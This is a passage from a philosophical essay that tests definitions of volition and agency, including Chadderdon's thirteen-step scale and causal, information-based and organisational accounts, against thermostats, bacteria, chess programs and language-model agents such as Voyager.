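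That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a definition that is too broad may only need another condition. Chadderdon added one. His final definition of volition is "the capacity for adaptive decision-making". A system makes decisions if differences in its surroundings and internal state select what it does. The decisions are adaptive if they help it meet its goals, which are things it approaches or avoids. A clock has no goals, so it has no volition. The system need not learn or be aware of anything, although Chadderdon suspects that consciousness plays a part in the more advanced kinds of decision.

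The definition covers selecting an action but leaves out starting one. Chadderdon brings starting back in as the first test on the scale.

### The thirteen steps

Levels 0 to 3 are, in his terms, non-volitional systems, instinct-driven automata, "contained self" organisms and "extended self" organisms.

| Step | Added feature | Test question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 Inanimate object | None | None | Rock |
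| 0.1 Schizoid automaton | Acts by itself | Does it act without obvious outside prompting? | Clock |
| 0.2 Reactive automaton | Reacts to surroundings | Do outside events change what it does? | Running car engine |
| 1.0 Value-driven automaton | Has a goal | Does it appear to be trying to approach or avoid something? | Thermostat |
| 1.1 Modal value-driven automaton | Switches between goals | Does it have different goals in different conditions? | Pac-Man ghost |
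| 2.0 Pavlovian organism | Learns | Does it develop new and useful ways to approach or avoid things? | Simple animal that learns preferences |
| 2.1 Ideational organism | Short-term memory | Can it do a task that needs working memory? | Animal that fetches an object it has just seen |
| 2.2 Recollective organism | Long-term memory | Can it do a task that needs long-term memory? | Animal that remembers particular events |
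| 2.3 Deliberative organism | "What if" reasoning | Can it evaluate several possibilities without acting on them? | Animal that finds its way through complex spaces |
| 3.0 Social organism | Social signals | Does it send social cues and respond to them selectively? | Dog |
| 3.1 Manipulative organism | Handles objects | Can it pick things up and move them around? | Chimpanzee |
| 3.2 Symbolic organism | Language | Does it use a language with both syntax and meaning? | Human before writing |
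| 3.3 Cultural organism | Stored symbols | Does it store knowledge in symbols outside itself? | Literate human |

To rate a system, we start at 0.0 and ask the questions in order until we reach the first "no". The system's rank is that of the last question answered "yes".

A plain thermostat switches the heating on without anyone touching it, so it apparently passes 0.1. Its behavior depends on the temperature, so it passes 0.2, and it appears to be trying to keep the room near a set point, so it passes 1.0. It has only one goal, so it fails 1.1 and ranks 1.0. A model with a lower setting for the night arguably has two goals, which would put it at 1.1. One that learns when its owner comes home would pass 2.0 and so cross what Chadderdon calls "the Great Divide of volition".

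In a supplement to his paper, Chadderdon rates a ghost from Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player's character through a maze. The ghost moves by itself (0.1), follows Pac-Man around (0.2) and tries to reach him (1.0). When Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghost runs away instead (1.1). It never learns, so it fails 2.0 and ranks 1.1. Chadderdon puts insects at roughly the same step, but notes that some can probably learn. The tethered fly that stopped turning left to avoid the heat would pass 2.0, so an animal's rank may depend on whether anyone has run the right experiment.

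A scrub-jay flies about unprompted, reacts to its surroundings, approaches food and behaves differently when hungry and when full, so it reaches level 1.1. It also learns (2.0) and can presumably keep a cue in mind for a short time (2.1). Chadderdon cites jays as strong evidence of long-term memory (2.2), because they seem to remember where they hid their food and do not return for perishable food hidden too long ago.

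The next question, at 2.3, is harder to answer because a jay that skips a rotten store may have compared going there with going elsewhere, or it may have learned to avoid old stores of that kind. The jay stays at 2.2 if we answer "no", but "yes" moves it up three steps to 3.1, with the chimpanzee, because it also passes the next two tests by calling to other jays and carrying food in its beak.

Chadderdon cites better evidence that chimpanzees deliberate. In 1970 researchers gave a chimpanzee named Julia a set of locked boxes containing keys to other boxes, the last of which held food. She picked the correct starting key on her first attempt, which suggests she had worked out the sequence before starting.

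### An idle chess program

Chadderdon gives a chess program several incompatible ratings. He says it might belong at 1.1 because it pursues goals that vary with the position on the board. It also tries out and evaluates moves, as a system at 2.3 does. Yet one could argue that it belongs at 0.0, with rocks, because it often sits idle until somebody presses a key. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that a chess-playing system's volition is real "precisely because the system engages in choosing behavior".

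If sitting idle counts as failing the first test, the program can score only 0.0 under his procedure. If someone then adds a timer that makes it start a game against itself every morning, it passes 0.1 and rises to 1.1, although it picks its moves exactly as before. It still gets no credit for comparing moves, because it does not learn and so stops at 2.0.

A ladder like this works only if each ability requires the ones below it. Long division requires subtraction, for example, so a pupil who passes a division test does not need a subtraction test as well. Chadderdon says that each level includes the features of all the earlier ones. This cannot be true of machines in general, because the chess program compares possibilities without learning and without acting unprompted. It may not be true of people either. The patient with akinetic mutism who does almost nothing until the telephone rings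 would seem to fail 0.1, but she clearly does not belong at the same level as a rock.

It isn't even clear that the chess program fails 0.1. Chadderdon explains that a system passes if gravity and other outside forces cannot explain its movement. The program passes on that reading, because no outside force moves the bishop across the screen. If a system must instead act without any outside event triggering it, the chess program fails, but so does a thermostat that switches on only when the room cools. Requiring continuous activity, as Chadderdon also suggests, doesn't help either, because a chess program can monitor the keyboard all the time, just as a thermostat may monitor the temperature.

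Chadderdon admits in the supplement that the objection to a single line of steps may be one of the most legitimate. He replies that the order roughly follows evolution, from insects through fish, amphibians and reptiles to mammals and then people. He notes exceptions, since short-term and long-term memory probably developed in parallel and many insects live in societies. A rough order may be good enough for animals, but designers can give a machine almost any ability without the others, and Chadderdon wanted the scale partly to compare machines with animals. He also doubted that a machine could truly use symbols before it had reached the earlier levels. Language models make that order seem less certain, because they can write fluent text yet do nothing until someone prompts them.

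### What an observer sees

Volition begins at 1.0 on the scale, which a system reaches if it "appears" to be trying to approach or avoid something. People see purposes very easily, and Chadderdon himself cites research in which they perceived intentions in the way things moved.

One of his examples shows the risk. He gives a score of 0.2 to a robot that drives straight ahead but turns randomly whenever someone claps. Suppose a child claps each time the robot heads for a wall and keeps clapping until it heads elsewhere. A visitor watching through a window, unable to hear her, would think the robot was avoiding walls and score it 1.0. But the goal is the child's, and when she stops clapping, the robot drives into the wall.

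Some researchers who study people's reactions to robots deliberately measure how much agency a robot appears to have. The HRI Scale Database (2024), a collection of questionnaires about human–robot interaction, includes one that defines perceived agency by what an outside observer may assume about the causes of a machine's actions. Another, the *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)*, measures how much people attribute agency or morality to a machine, whether or not it has them. These perceptions are reasonable to measure, but Chadderdon was trying to measure volition itself.

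Experiments like those on rats test whether behaviour depends on its result, so they could be used in place of the word "appears". For the robot, taking the child out of the room would be a sufficient test.

For systems higher on the scale, Chadderdon already recommends looking inside. At 2.3, he suggests checking whether the system repeatedly retrieves something from memory and evaluates it before acting. Researchers would have to find both retrieval and evaluation, since a rat's brain activity can sweep left and right even when the rat has no choice to make.

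### Hands, speech and writing

Level 3 draws on the philosopher Andy Clark's idea of the extended mind, in which tools and other things outside the body can be part of a creature's thinking. Chadderdon argues that they also extend its volition by giving it more ways to reach its goals. He also takes into account how widely and for how long a creature can affect the world. An ant affects a small area for a short time, whereas a modern human may affect the whole globe for decades.

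Chadderdon's tests always place a person who can write above one who cannot, which mixes volition with power. A committee member selects and starts her vote in the same way whether her committee runs a village hall or a national budget. Writing can sometimes improve the selection itself, and Locke's drunkard might keep his resolution better if he wrote it down and pinned it to the door. But a person who cannot write may weigh reasons just as carefully as one who can.

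Because scoring stops at the first "no", a woman with paralysed arms and legs fails 3.1, as she cannot pick things up and move them around. She ranks 3.0, with dogs and horses, even if she has just dictated a novel. Chadderdon surely did not intend this, and he acknowledges that his hierarchy risks being too centred on humans. His defence of it as a rough guide to evolution does not resolve this case, because the woman has the later ability without the earlier one.

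### Dennett's tower

Chadderdon based the scale partly on Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test", a simpler account of how minds evolved. As Godfrey-Smith (2025) explains in *Towers and Trees*, the tower has four kinds of creature:

- Darwinian creatures adapt only through genetic mutation and natural selection.
- Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives.
- Popperian creatures can test an action internally and discard it if the result looks bad.
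- Gregorian creatures also use social tools, especially language.

Darwinian creatures correspond to Chadderdon's Level 1, Skinnerian creatures to 2.0 and Popperian creatures to 2.3. Gregorian creatures correspond roughly to Level 3, though Dennett puts more emphasis on language.

The tower is more coherent than the scale because every floor concerns how possible actions arise and how the bad ones get eliminated. It has no separate floor for having hands. But the chess program does not fit the tower either, since it tests moves internally and has never learned by trial and error. This matters less for Dennett, who was describing innovations in evolution and did not need to rank every machine. Dennett (2019) called all four kinds "deliberately oversimplified" and admitted that he had said too little about how evolution got from one to the next.

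### Boden's three dimensions

In *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993), Margaret Boden, who worked on the philosophy of AI, began with two conflicting intuitions. An ant seems less autonomous if the ground in front of it determines every turn it takes, yet a robot that carries out a plan someone has put into it seems a mere puppet. She reconciled these intuitions by arguing that autonomy has several dimensions, three of which are crucial.

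The first is how far a creature's responses depend on its own past as well as its present surroundings. The second is how far the mechanisms that control it are self-generated rather than imposed from outside. The third is how far the creature can reflect on these mechanisms, or change them to suit its wider interests or the problem at hand.

Boden illustrates the second dimension with "Boids", simulated birds that each follow three rules: keep a minimum distance from other objects, match the average velocity of their neighbours, and move towards the middle of them. The Boids form a flock that divides around an obstacle and joins up again, although none of the rules is about flocks.

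Chadderdon cites Boden's dimensions but paraphrases the second as whether the controlling mechanisms develop over time instead of being fixed at the start. The Boids' rules never change, so they would score nothing in Chadderdon's version, but their flocking counts for something in Boden's because it emerges as they interact and nobody wrote it into their design.

A conventional chess program scores low on all three dimensions. It responds mainly to the current position, its makers supplied its methods, and it cannot revise them. These are better reasons to doubt that it has much volition than the fact that it waits for a key press.

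### Sloman's many distinctions

Aaron Sloman, then Boden's colleague at the University of Sussex, thought the whole search for a dividing line was a mistake. He argued this in *How to dispose of the free will issue*, which the mailing list AIList Digest (1988) circulated and which appeared in print in 1992. Anyone who examines possible designs for agents in detail, he wrote, will find no single distinction between free and unfree ones, but many smaller distinctions that a robot engineer, or evolution, could settle either way. He listed about a dozen, including these:

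- Can the agent store and compare several motives, or does it have only one at a time?
- Do its motives all come from one overriding goal, such as winning a game, or from independent sources such as thirst and curiosity?
- Can it examine and change whatever generates its motives, or do these changes merely happen to it?
- Can one part of it pursue a goal that the part in charge did not give it?

Each distinction gives a different meaning of "free", which Sloman labelled free(1), free(2) and so on. He thought that if something is free in one sense but not in another, the question of whether it is really free has no answer. He compared this to asking whether viruses are alive. The everyday word "life" separates mice from stones but is too imprecise to settle every case.

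Locke's drunkard shows the advantage of this approach. He can compare his health with his usual glass, so he is free in the first sense on the list. But his craving has grown as a side effect of his drinking, outside his control, and Sloman gives addiction as an example of this. On Chadderdon's scale, a drunkard who can write ranks 3.3, the same as a sober neighbour who can write.

In a lecture on consciousness, reported in Times Higher Education's *Design for a table of the mind*, Sloman rejected the idea that consciousness is simply present or absent, but called treating it as a matter of degree another tempting mistake. A scale of volition with 13 levels still ranks everything along one dimension. McCarthy allowed for differences of both degree and kind when he wrote that some agents have more free will than others, "or free will of different kinds", though he was thinking mainly of what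 would make robots useful.

Sloman's long list of distinctions doesn't show which ones matter for deciding whether a particular act was voluntary. He did accept that in everyday life people understand perfectly well the question of whether a man went somewhere of his own free will or because a woman made him. A definition of volition can likewise pick out the few distinctions its users need.

None of this satisfies incompatibilists. *Fisher's Argument*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, describes one who argued against Boden and Sloman that nothing in AI can reconcile the necessity found in science with the possibility that free action requires. As a compromise, Chadderdon suggests that such critics treat his scale as a specification for machines that merely simulate volition. An engineer would build the same features whether the volition was real or simulated.

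### A profile instead of a rank

Chadderdon says his list of features is useful even to people who disagree about the order. They could keep the tests, drop the rule about stopping at the first "no", and record every answer. The table does this for four of the tests, alongside the rank from the original procedure.

| | Acts unprompted | Pursues a goal | Learns | Compares possibilities | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
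| Rock | No | No | No | No | 0.0 |
| Chess program | No | Yes | No | Yes | 0.0 |
| Pac-Man ghost | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1.1 |
| Chimpanzee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.1 |

The chess program ranks the same as a rock but has a very different profile, and it can do something the higher-ranked ghost cannot. An engineer could use the profile to see exactly what each machine lacks, and a reader who thinks learning matters more than acting unprompted can weigh the profile accordingly.

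We can no longer rank every system against every other. We can still say that one system has at least as much volition as another if it passes every test that the other passes. By that rule, the chimpanzee ranks above the ghost and the chess program, and the rock ranks below them, but neither of those two ranks above the other. McCarthy's comparison of situations works in much the same way. When two systems each have an ability that the other lacks, their ranking depends on how much weight someone gives to each ability.

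A scale can report both an overall level and a profile of abilities. *ConsScale*, Conscious Robots' scale for machine consciousness, gives each creature a level, a chart of its cognitive abilities and a numerical score.

Other researchers do not appear to have taken up Chadderdon's scale. ConsScale looks similar but is about consciousness. In *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems*, Zenil (2014) also set out to compare living things with machines, but used a behavioural metric instead of a ladder of abilities. List, who like Chadderdon draws on Dennett, returned to a short set of conditions that a system must meet.

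## Physical definitions tested on a thermostat and a living cell

Chadderdon credited a thermostat with a little volition because it "appears" to be trying to keep a room at a set temperature. Other researchers have proposed definitions that don't rely on appearances. Some are causal and depend on whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different results. Others are organisational and depend on whether a system makes and maintains itself.

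Two simple systems show how these approaches differ. The first is a thermostat that turns a heater on when a room is colder than 20 degrees and off when it is warmer. The second is a bacterium in water with more sugar on one side than the other. It swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so over time it drifts towards the side with more sugar.

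### Rewiring the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule linking what it observes to what it does, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper introduces this definition with the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock isn't trying to stop the water, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise its profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

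The definition also distinguishes the vote from the kick. If the chair announced that a raised arm now counted against the proposal, a committee member who supported it would keep her arm down, but the patient's leg would kick regardless of the effect.

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into an experiment, using an imaginary mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse can set off left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it sets off to the left, 30% of the time. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips the opposite way three-quarters of the time, the two figures swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should learn to set off left.

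Two further checks show what the mouse is adapting to. If its moves no longer affect where it ends up, it should stop adjusting them to the position of the cheese. If its position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, it should stop adjusting them to the ice. A mouse that still adjusted to the ice would apparently care about being on a particular square for its own sake, not just to get cheese.

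This intervention test resembles the experiments that break the link between a rat's lever and its food, and it must likewise give the mouse a chance to discover what has changed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the same idea, but acknowledges that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour.

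Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room. At 18 degrees the thermostat turns the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a different thermostat. So under their definition, the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent.

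A controller that learns could pass the test by itself. If it recorded the temperature, it could learn that the room cooled whenever the machine was on, and start using the machine only when the room was too warm. But if the manufacturer trained the controller in the factory and then fixed its policy, it would fail as the plain thermostat does. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a program's behaviour. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy.

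They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is useful for their purpose of finding AI systems that might pursue dangerous goals, but less useful for defining volition, which requires that the system that acts also be the one that adapts. The thermostat's designers did the adapting, long before the thermostat began to operate. The goal is therefore theirs, just as the goal was the child's when a child's claps steered a robot away from walls.

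The bacterium does little better than the thermostat. Biologists have known since the 1960s that some bacteria swim towards chemicals they cannot use as food. A bacterium that did this until it starved would resemble a rat that kept pressing a lever for food it no longer wanted. Over many generations, natural selection might favour bacteria that ignored the useless chemical. The system that adapted would then be the bacterium together with its evolution, much as it is the thermostat together with its designers.

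### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They described a system in two ways: as a device, with a rule for what it does in each situation, and as an agent, which mostly takes the best action for some goal. They then compared how probable each description made the system's actual behaviour. If the two descriptions are equally likely to begin with, then:

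P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour, if an agent) / [P(behaviour, if an agent) + P(behaviour, if a device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the agent description made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device description did. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device description fit its moves much better. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, so it did not have to be efficient.

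In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The agent description did better if the calculation allowed the goal to change, but otherwise the device description did better. A calculation that assumes a fixed goal could therefore make someone who changed her mind look more like a machine than an agent.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge", because "start heating if it's cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The same seems true of the bacterium, since "tumble less when sugar is increasing" is about as simple as "get to the sugar". Their clearest example of an agent is a neural network from the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a long list of numbers, but the goal of winning is easy to state. They consider the network an agent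 even when it picks its moves without searching ahead.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this method. First, a single yes-or-no decision is so simple to describe that mentioning a goal cannot make the description shorter. Second, the method uses only what a system actually does, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent. The second objection is more serious for a definition of volition, because a longer record of behaviour would deal with the first, but no record of the rock in one pipe would show what it would do in a wider pipe.

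### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also started from Dennett, but proposed a score instead of a choice between two descriptions. The score is higher the more a particular goal helps to predict what a system does. For a system that makes one decision, the formula is:

Goal-directedness = the highest value, over all models m, of the average of [log m(a, given s) − log(1/n)]

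Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action the system takes, and *n* is the number of actions available, so 1/*n* is the probability of guessing the action. Each model *m* gives the probability of each action for a system that achieves the goal to a certain degree and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. We try every degree of success and keep the model that predicts best. If the system makes several decisions, we add up the results for each decision.

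Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that direction a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50 (using natural logarithms). Guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

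The thermostat always turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one, so it scores 0.69 per decision for the goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees. If, hypothetically, the bacterium moved towards the sugar 60% of the time, it would score only 0.02. By this measure, a cheap device that never makes a mistake can easily be more goal-directed than a living cell.

After the electrician rewires the heater, the thermostat still scores 0.69, although it now always takes the worst action for the goal. MacDermott and colleagues designed the score to measure how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely by chance as consistent success. They point out that giving negative scores to systems that do worse than chance would distinguish the two.

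Even with that change, the score would not show in advance that the thermostat will fail to adapt, because it covers only the conditions a system meets. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour.

### Parts that make one another

A biologist at Queen's University Belfast took the organisational approach. Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, set out these requirements for free will, most of which concern selecting and starting actions:

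1. There is a self to do the determining.
2. More than one option has some chance of happening.
3. Something inside the system chooses among the options, and not merely at random.
4. The options come from an internal model of the self, which can calculate what would follow from each response.
5. The system evaluates the options using a goal it generates itself.
6. For "deep" free will, there are at least two nested levels of choice and goal.

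Farnsworth relies on List's argument about levels for the second requirement, so he does not need the underlying physics to be indeterministic. The fourth and fifth requirements resemble McCarthy's simple free will. The sixth would apply to a man who wants to drink a bottle of whisky but resists because he knows the consequences.

The first requirement is more unusual, because for Farnsworth a self must have organisational closure, meaning that its parts jointly produce and maintain one another. He illustrates this with networks of chemical reactions that take in simple molecules as food. Such a network is closed if its reactions make all its other molecules from the food, and if molecules in the network catalyse (speed up) every reaction. For example, molecule A might catalyse the reaction that makes B, while B catalyses the reaction that makes A. A bacterial cell is organised in the same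 way on a much larger scale. It needs food and energy from outside, but it makes its own parts.

Farnsworth regards a Mars rover as a sophisticated tool. People gathered its materials, assembled and programmed it, and gave it its goal. He thinks the rover and its human design team together seem to meet the closure condition, but the rover alone does not. This lack of closure is his main reason for denying that present robots have free will. He thinks an ordinary computer could in principle do the calculations his other requirements call for.

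The thermostat fails the first requirement because it cannot make its own parts or replace a worn switch. It also fails the fifth, because its owner sets the temperature. The bacterium meets the first but probably not all the others. Farnsworth says a bacterium that seeks glucose has a goal but no choice about how to pursue it. Two internal variables control how it swims, and if it could adjust them according to a plan of its own, it would have the second level of choice. He also suspects that a single cell lacks the computing power to model itself, although he says nobody has established this. But he attributes free will to a wide range of organisms, perhaps including fairly simple ones that can learn.

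### Whether a chooser must build itself

Farnsworth requires self-construction partly to answer Strawson's regress about being responsible for the way one is, since a cell has at least helped to make itself. But he accepts that an agent's highest goal must come from chance, natural selection or design, not from the agent's free choice, and he concludes that no agent is ultimately free. Self-construction therefore does not defeat Strawson's argument. If no agent can be ultimately free, the lack of ultimate freedom is a poor reason to deny that robots have volition.

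It is also unclear why a goal from natural selection should count as internal when a goal from a designer does not. Farnsworth's best answer is that the goal of surviving and reproducing is part of how an organism is organised, and the organism would not exist without it. The thermostat would be just as intact if its owner changed the setting to 5 degrees. This difference is real, but it concerns what is at stake for a system rather than how the system selects its actions.

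Organisational closure is too strict a condition for volition. A committee member with a pacemaker depends on a part that her body did not make and cannot repair, but she votes as voluntarily as she did before the operation. A defender of closure could reply that the rest of her body still maintains itself. But suppose surgeons gradually replaced all her organs with manufactured ones that technicians had to service. If she still voted for her own reasons, and would still keep her arm down when she disliked a proposal, it would be odd to say that she had lost the capacity to choose.

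Closure is not sufficient for volition either, since a man in dreamless sleep still digests food and replaces his cells. It also does not show which movements belong to the agent. The hand that shut the door was part of the girl's self-maintaining body, but she did not regard that act as her own.

### Information that keeps a system going

Closure may still help explain why anything matters to a system. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) turned a related idea into a measurement that doesn't require a system to have built itself. They object that if a scientist assigns a goal to a system, information that serves the goal has meaning for the scientist, not the system. So they look for the information a system needs to keep existing.

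The method is to scramble the connection between a system and its surroundings, wait for a chosen time, and see how much worse the system does:

Value of information = viability without scrambling − viability with scrambling

Viability is the system's "degree of existence". Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure it by how low the system's entropy is. Roughly, entropy is low when the system stays within a small range of states, and it rises when the system disperses into many, as a rock does when it crumbles to dust.

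If we swap rocks between fields, they are about as likely to be intact a year later as if we had left them in place, so the value of their information is very low. A hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean under cool air would also last about as well over the next hour. But birds that remember where they hid food would not find it if we moved them to random places, and more of them would die within a year, so the value of their information is high.

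The thermostat resembles the rock, because its metal and plastic would normally last just as long if we connected its sensor to a room in another house. But if the bacterium's receptors registered the sugar levels in another dish, it would no longer find food reliably and would be more likely to starve. The method therefore distinguishes the bacterium from the thermostat without relying on who made either of them.

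The value can also be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, and call such behaviour "pathological". A hunger striker also uses information about food in a way that shortens her life, but her refusal is more deliberate than most people's choices about what to eat. Information that helps a system survive may help us find living agents, but a voluntary act need not help anyone survive.

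The table gives the results for both systems.

| | Thermostat | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts if its actions have different results | No, unless we include its designers | Apparently not, unless we include natural selection |
| Easier to describe as an agent or a device | About equal | Probably about equal |
| Goal-directedness for each decision | 0.69 | 0.02, if it moves towards the sugar 60% of the time |
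| Parts make and maintain one another | No | Yes |
| Calculates the results of its options | No | Probably not |
| Needs information to go on existing | No | Yes |

The bacterium has much more at stake than the thermostat, but we have little evidence that it is better at choosing. The learning controller finds out what its actions do and adjusts them accordingly, though nothing happens to it if the room freezes. Volition seems to depend more on this kind of learning than on having something at stake. Anyone who thinks a system has goals of its own only if it has something to lose will disagree.

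### Organisms as causes, and consciousness

In *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell defend a view closer to Farnsworth's. They argue that a whole organism can cause things without anything as mysterious as Chisholm's prime mover. They list eight features that together make a system a cause in its own right, and treat each as a matter of degree. These include using energy to stay distinct from its surroundings, being active without outside prompting, working as an integrated whole, and having its own standards of what is good or bad for it. A bacterium has these features to a far greater degree than a thermostat.

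Another of their features is some indeterminacy at the lowest physical level, so the definition depends partly on an unsettled question about physics. The intervention test avoids this question, because a learning controller adapts to a rewired heater whether or not the motions of its electrons are fixed in advance.

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, instead tie free will to consciousness. They rely on integrated information theory, which aims to explain in physical terms what consciousness is and which systems have it. In their view, only things that exist in themselves, not merely for an outside observer, can truly cause anything. They identify consciousness with this intrinsic existence, so a system without consciousness could not truly cause what it does.

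On this theory, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so two controllers that behave identically but are wired differently could differ in whether they are conscious. We would then have to know which controller was conscious before we could say which was truly choosing. Farnsworth, by contrast, finds that his requirements can be met without consciousness. A working definition of volition is better kept separate from the question of consciousness, because researchers can already test whether a rat or a controller adapts to the results of its actions but do not agree on a test for consciousness.

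### Who draws the boundary

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no such test can show whether a system is an agent in itself. They start with four common conditions for agency: a system has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Checking each condition, they say, requires a choice that the system does not determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

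A thermostat shows why, since we could draw its boundary around the box on the wall or include the heater. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that whether it is the source of its action depends on which variables we put in our causal model. If we leave the real goal out of the model, their method labels whatever leads directly to that goal as the goal instead. We can also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Adaptation can be read in two ways as well, because a working thermostat changes what it does as the room cools but follows one fixed rule throughout.

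Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency depends on the frame chosen, and that this choice is arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later work. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside a system. It particularly criticises the definition in MacDermott and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They had already conceded part of the point, since their definition gives any system without randomness the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does.

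The choice of boundary is the easiest of the four to defend. "The thermostat does not adapt" and "the thermostat and its designers adapt" are both true, because they are about different systems. If a patient's kicks began to injure him, the doctor would stop tapping his knee, so the doctor and patient together would adapt, but the kick would still not be voluntary for the patient. Courts face the same problem when they decide whether a user or an AI company copied a novel, and they solve it by considering each party separately.

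Some boundaries are better than others. McCarthy and Hayes preferred to divide the world where few signals cross between the parts, and organisational closure gives a reason to draw a line around a cell. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the boundary, timescale and starting conditions that maximise the information a system needs to persist, which might pick out agents automatically. However, the anarchic hand shows that a boundary that suits an organism can be too wide for deciding who owns a movement.

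Interventions can rule out many trivial goals. Abel and colleagues rely on the fact that many goals fit the same behaviour, but they acknowledge that this holds when nobody intervenes. If a signal for 20 degrees began to freeze the room, the broken thermostat would keep sending it, so we have no reason to think it has a goal about temperature. Saying that its goal is to send the signal would add nothing to a description of what it does, because no change in the results could count against that goal.

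The choice of what counts as adapting is harder to remove. Suppose the learning controller takes a month to adjust after the heater starts cooling the room instead of warming it. It adapts over a year but follows a fixed rule over an hour, and physics doesn't determine which period is right. The reason for asking can settle the choice. A homeowner deciding whether to leave the controller alone for the winter can allow it a month, but an engineer who needs it to keep the pipes from freezing tonight cannot. If each states the system, the result and the time allowed, others can repeat the test and get the same answer.

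## Whether language-model agents have volition

A language-model agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools, memory and a task, so that its outputs become actions. Before testing an agent for volition, we have to decide what counts as part of it, just as we had to decide whether a thermostat includes its heater.

### From text to action

By itself, a language model only continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

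Suppose a committee secretary asks an agent to arrange the next meeting. Her request goes into the prompt, the text the model starts from, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a calendar and an email account. The model writes a command to open the calendar, and ordinary software runs it and adds the dates to the text. The model continues from there, perhaps by emailing a member who is away that week, and the loop repeats until the model writes that it has finished. If the agent has a memory, it can save a note such as "avoid Fridays" and read it next month.

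On List's account, free will would belong to the whole AI system rather than the computer that runs it, much as we attribute free will to people rather than to their brains. Volition also belongs to the whole system, since even sending an email takes both a model to write it and software to send it.

### Voyager's next task

The philosopher Frank Martela argued in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) that some language-model agents already meet List's three conditions: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. His two examples were Voyager, a real agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", an imaginary assassin drone. He claimed that we can explain what either of them does only by assuming that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

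Spitenik adds little evidence, because an imaginary drone has whatever abilities its inventor gives it. Voyager is a better test. It has three parts, according to *MindForge* (2024), which describes a later agent based on Voyager. One part proposes increasingly difficult tasks, another writes code for the current task and revises it after feedback from the game, and the third is a library of what Voyager has learned to do.

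For intentional agency, Voyager needs something like beliefs and desires. Its current task works like a desire, and the game's reports provide information about the state of the game. Martela says such agents create goals for themselves, and Voyager did create its own tasks. But it created them to pursue a long-term goal chosen by its makers, which *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) gives as "discovering as many diverse things as possible".

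We can check the other two conditions by changing the text that passes between Voyager's parts. If Voyager proposes mining iron, we can replace that task with catching a fish. If it then writes code for fishing, fishing was open to it in McCarthy and Hayes's sense. The same change tests causal control, since changing the task should change what Voyager does. Rewording the original task as "collect some iron ore" should still lead it to mine iron. Voyager's design suggests that it would pass these tests, though its code might fail at first.

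The claim that no other explanation will do is harder to defend. A mechanical account of a language model's billions of numbers would be useless to anyone watching Voyager play, but that isn't enough to justify explaining what Voyager does by its goals. A mechanical account of tomorrow's weather is also very complicated, and nobody explains the weather by goals. The explanation in terms of goals has to be useful in its own right. For Voyager it often is, because someone who knows that the current task is to mine iron can predict that it will look for a pickaxe.

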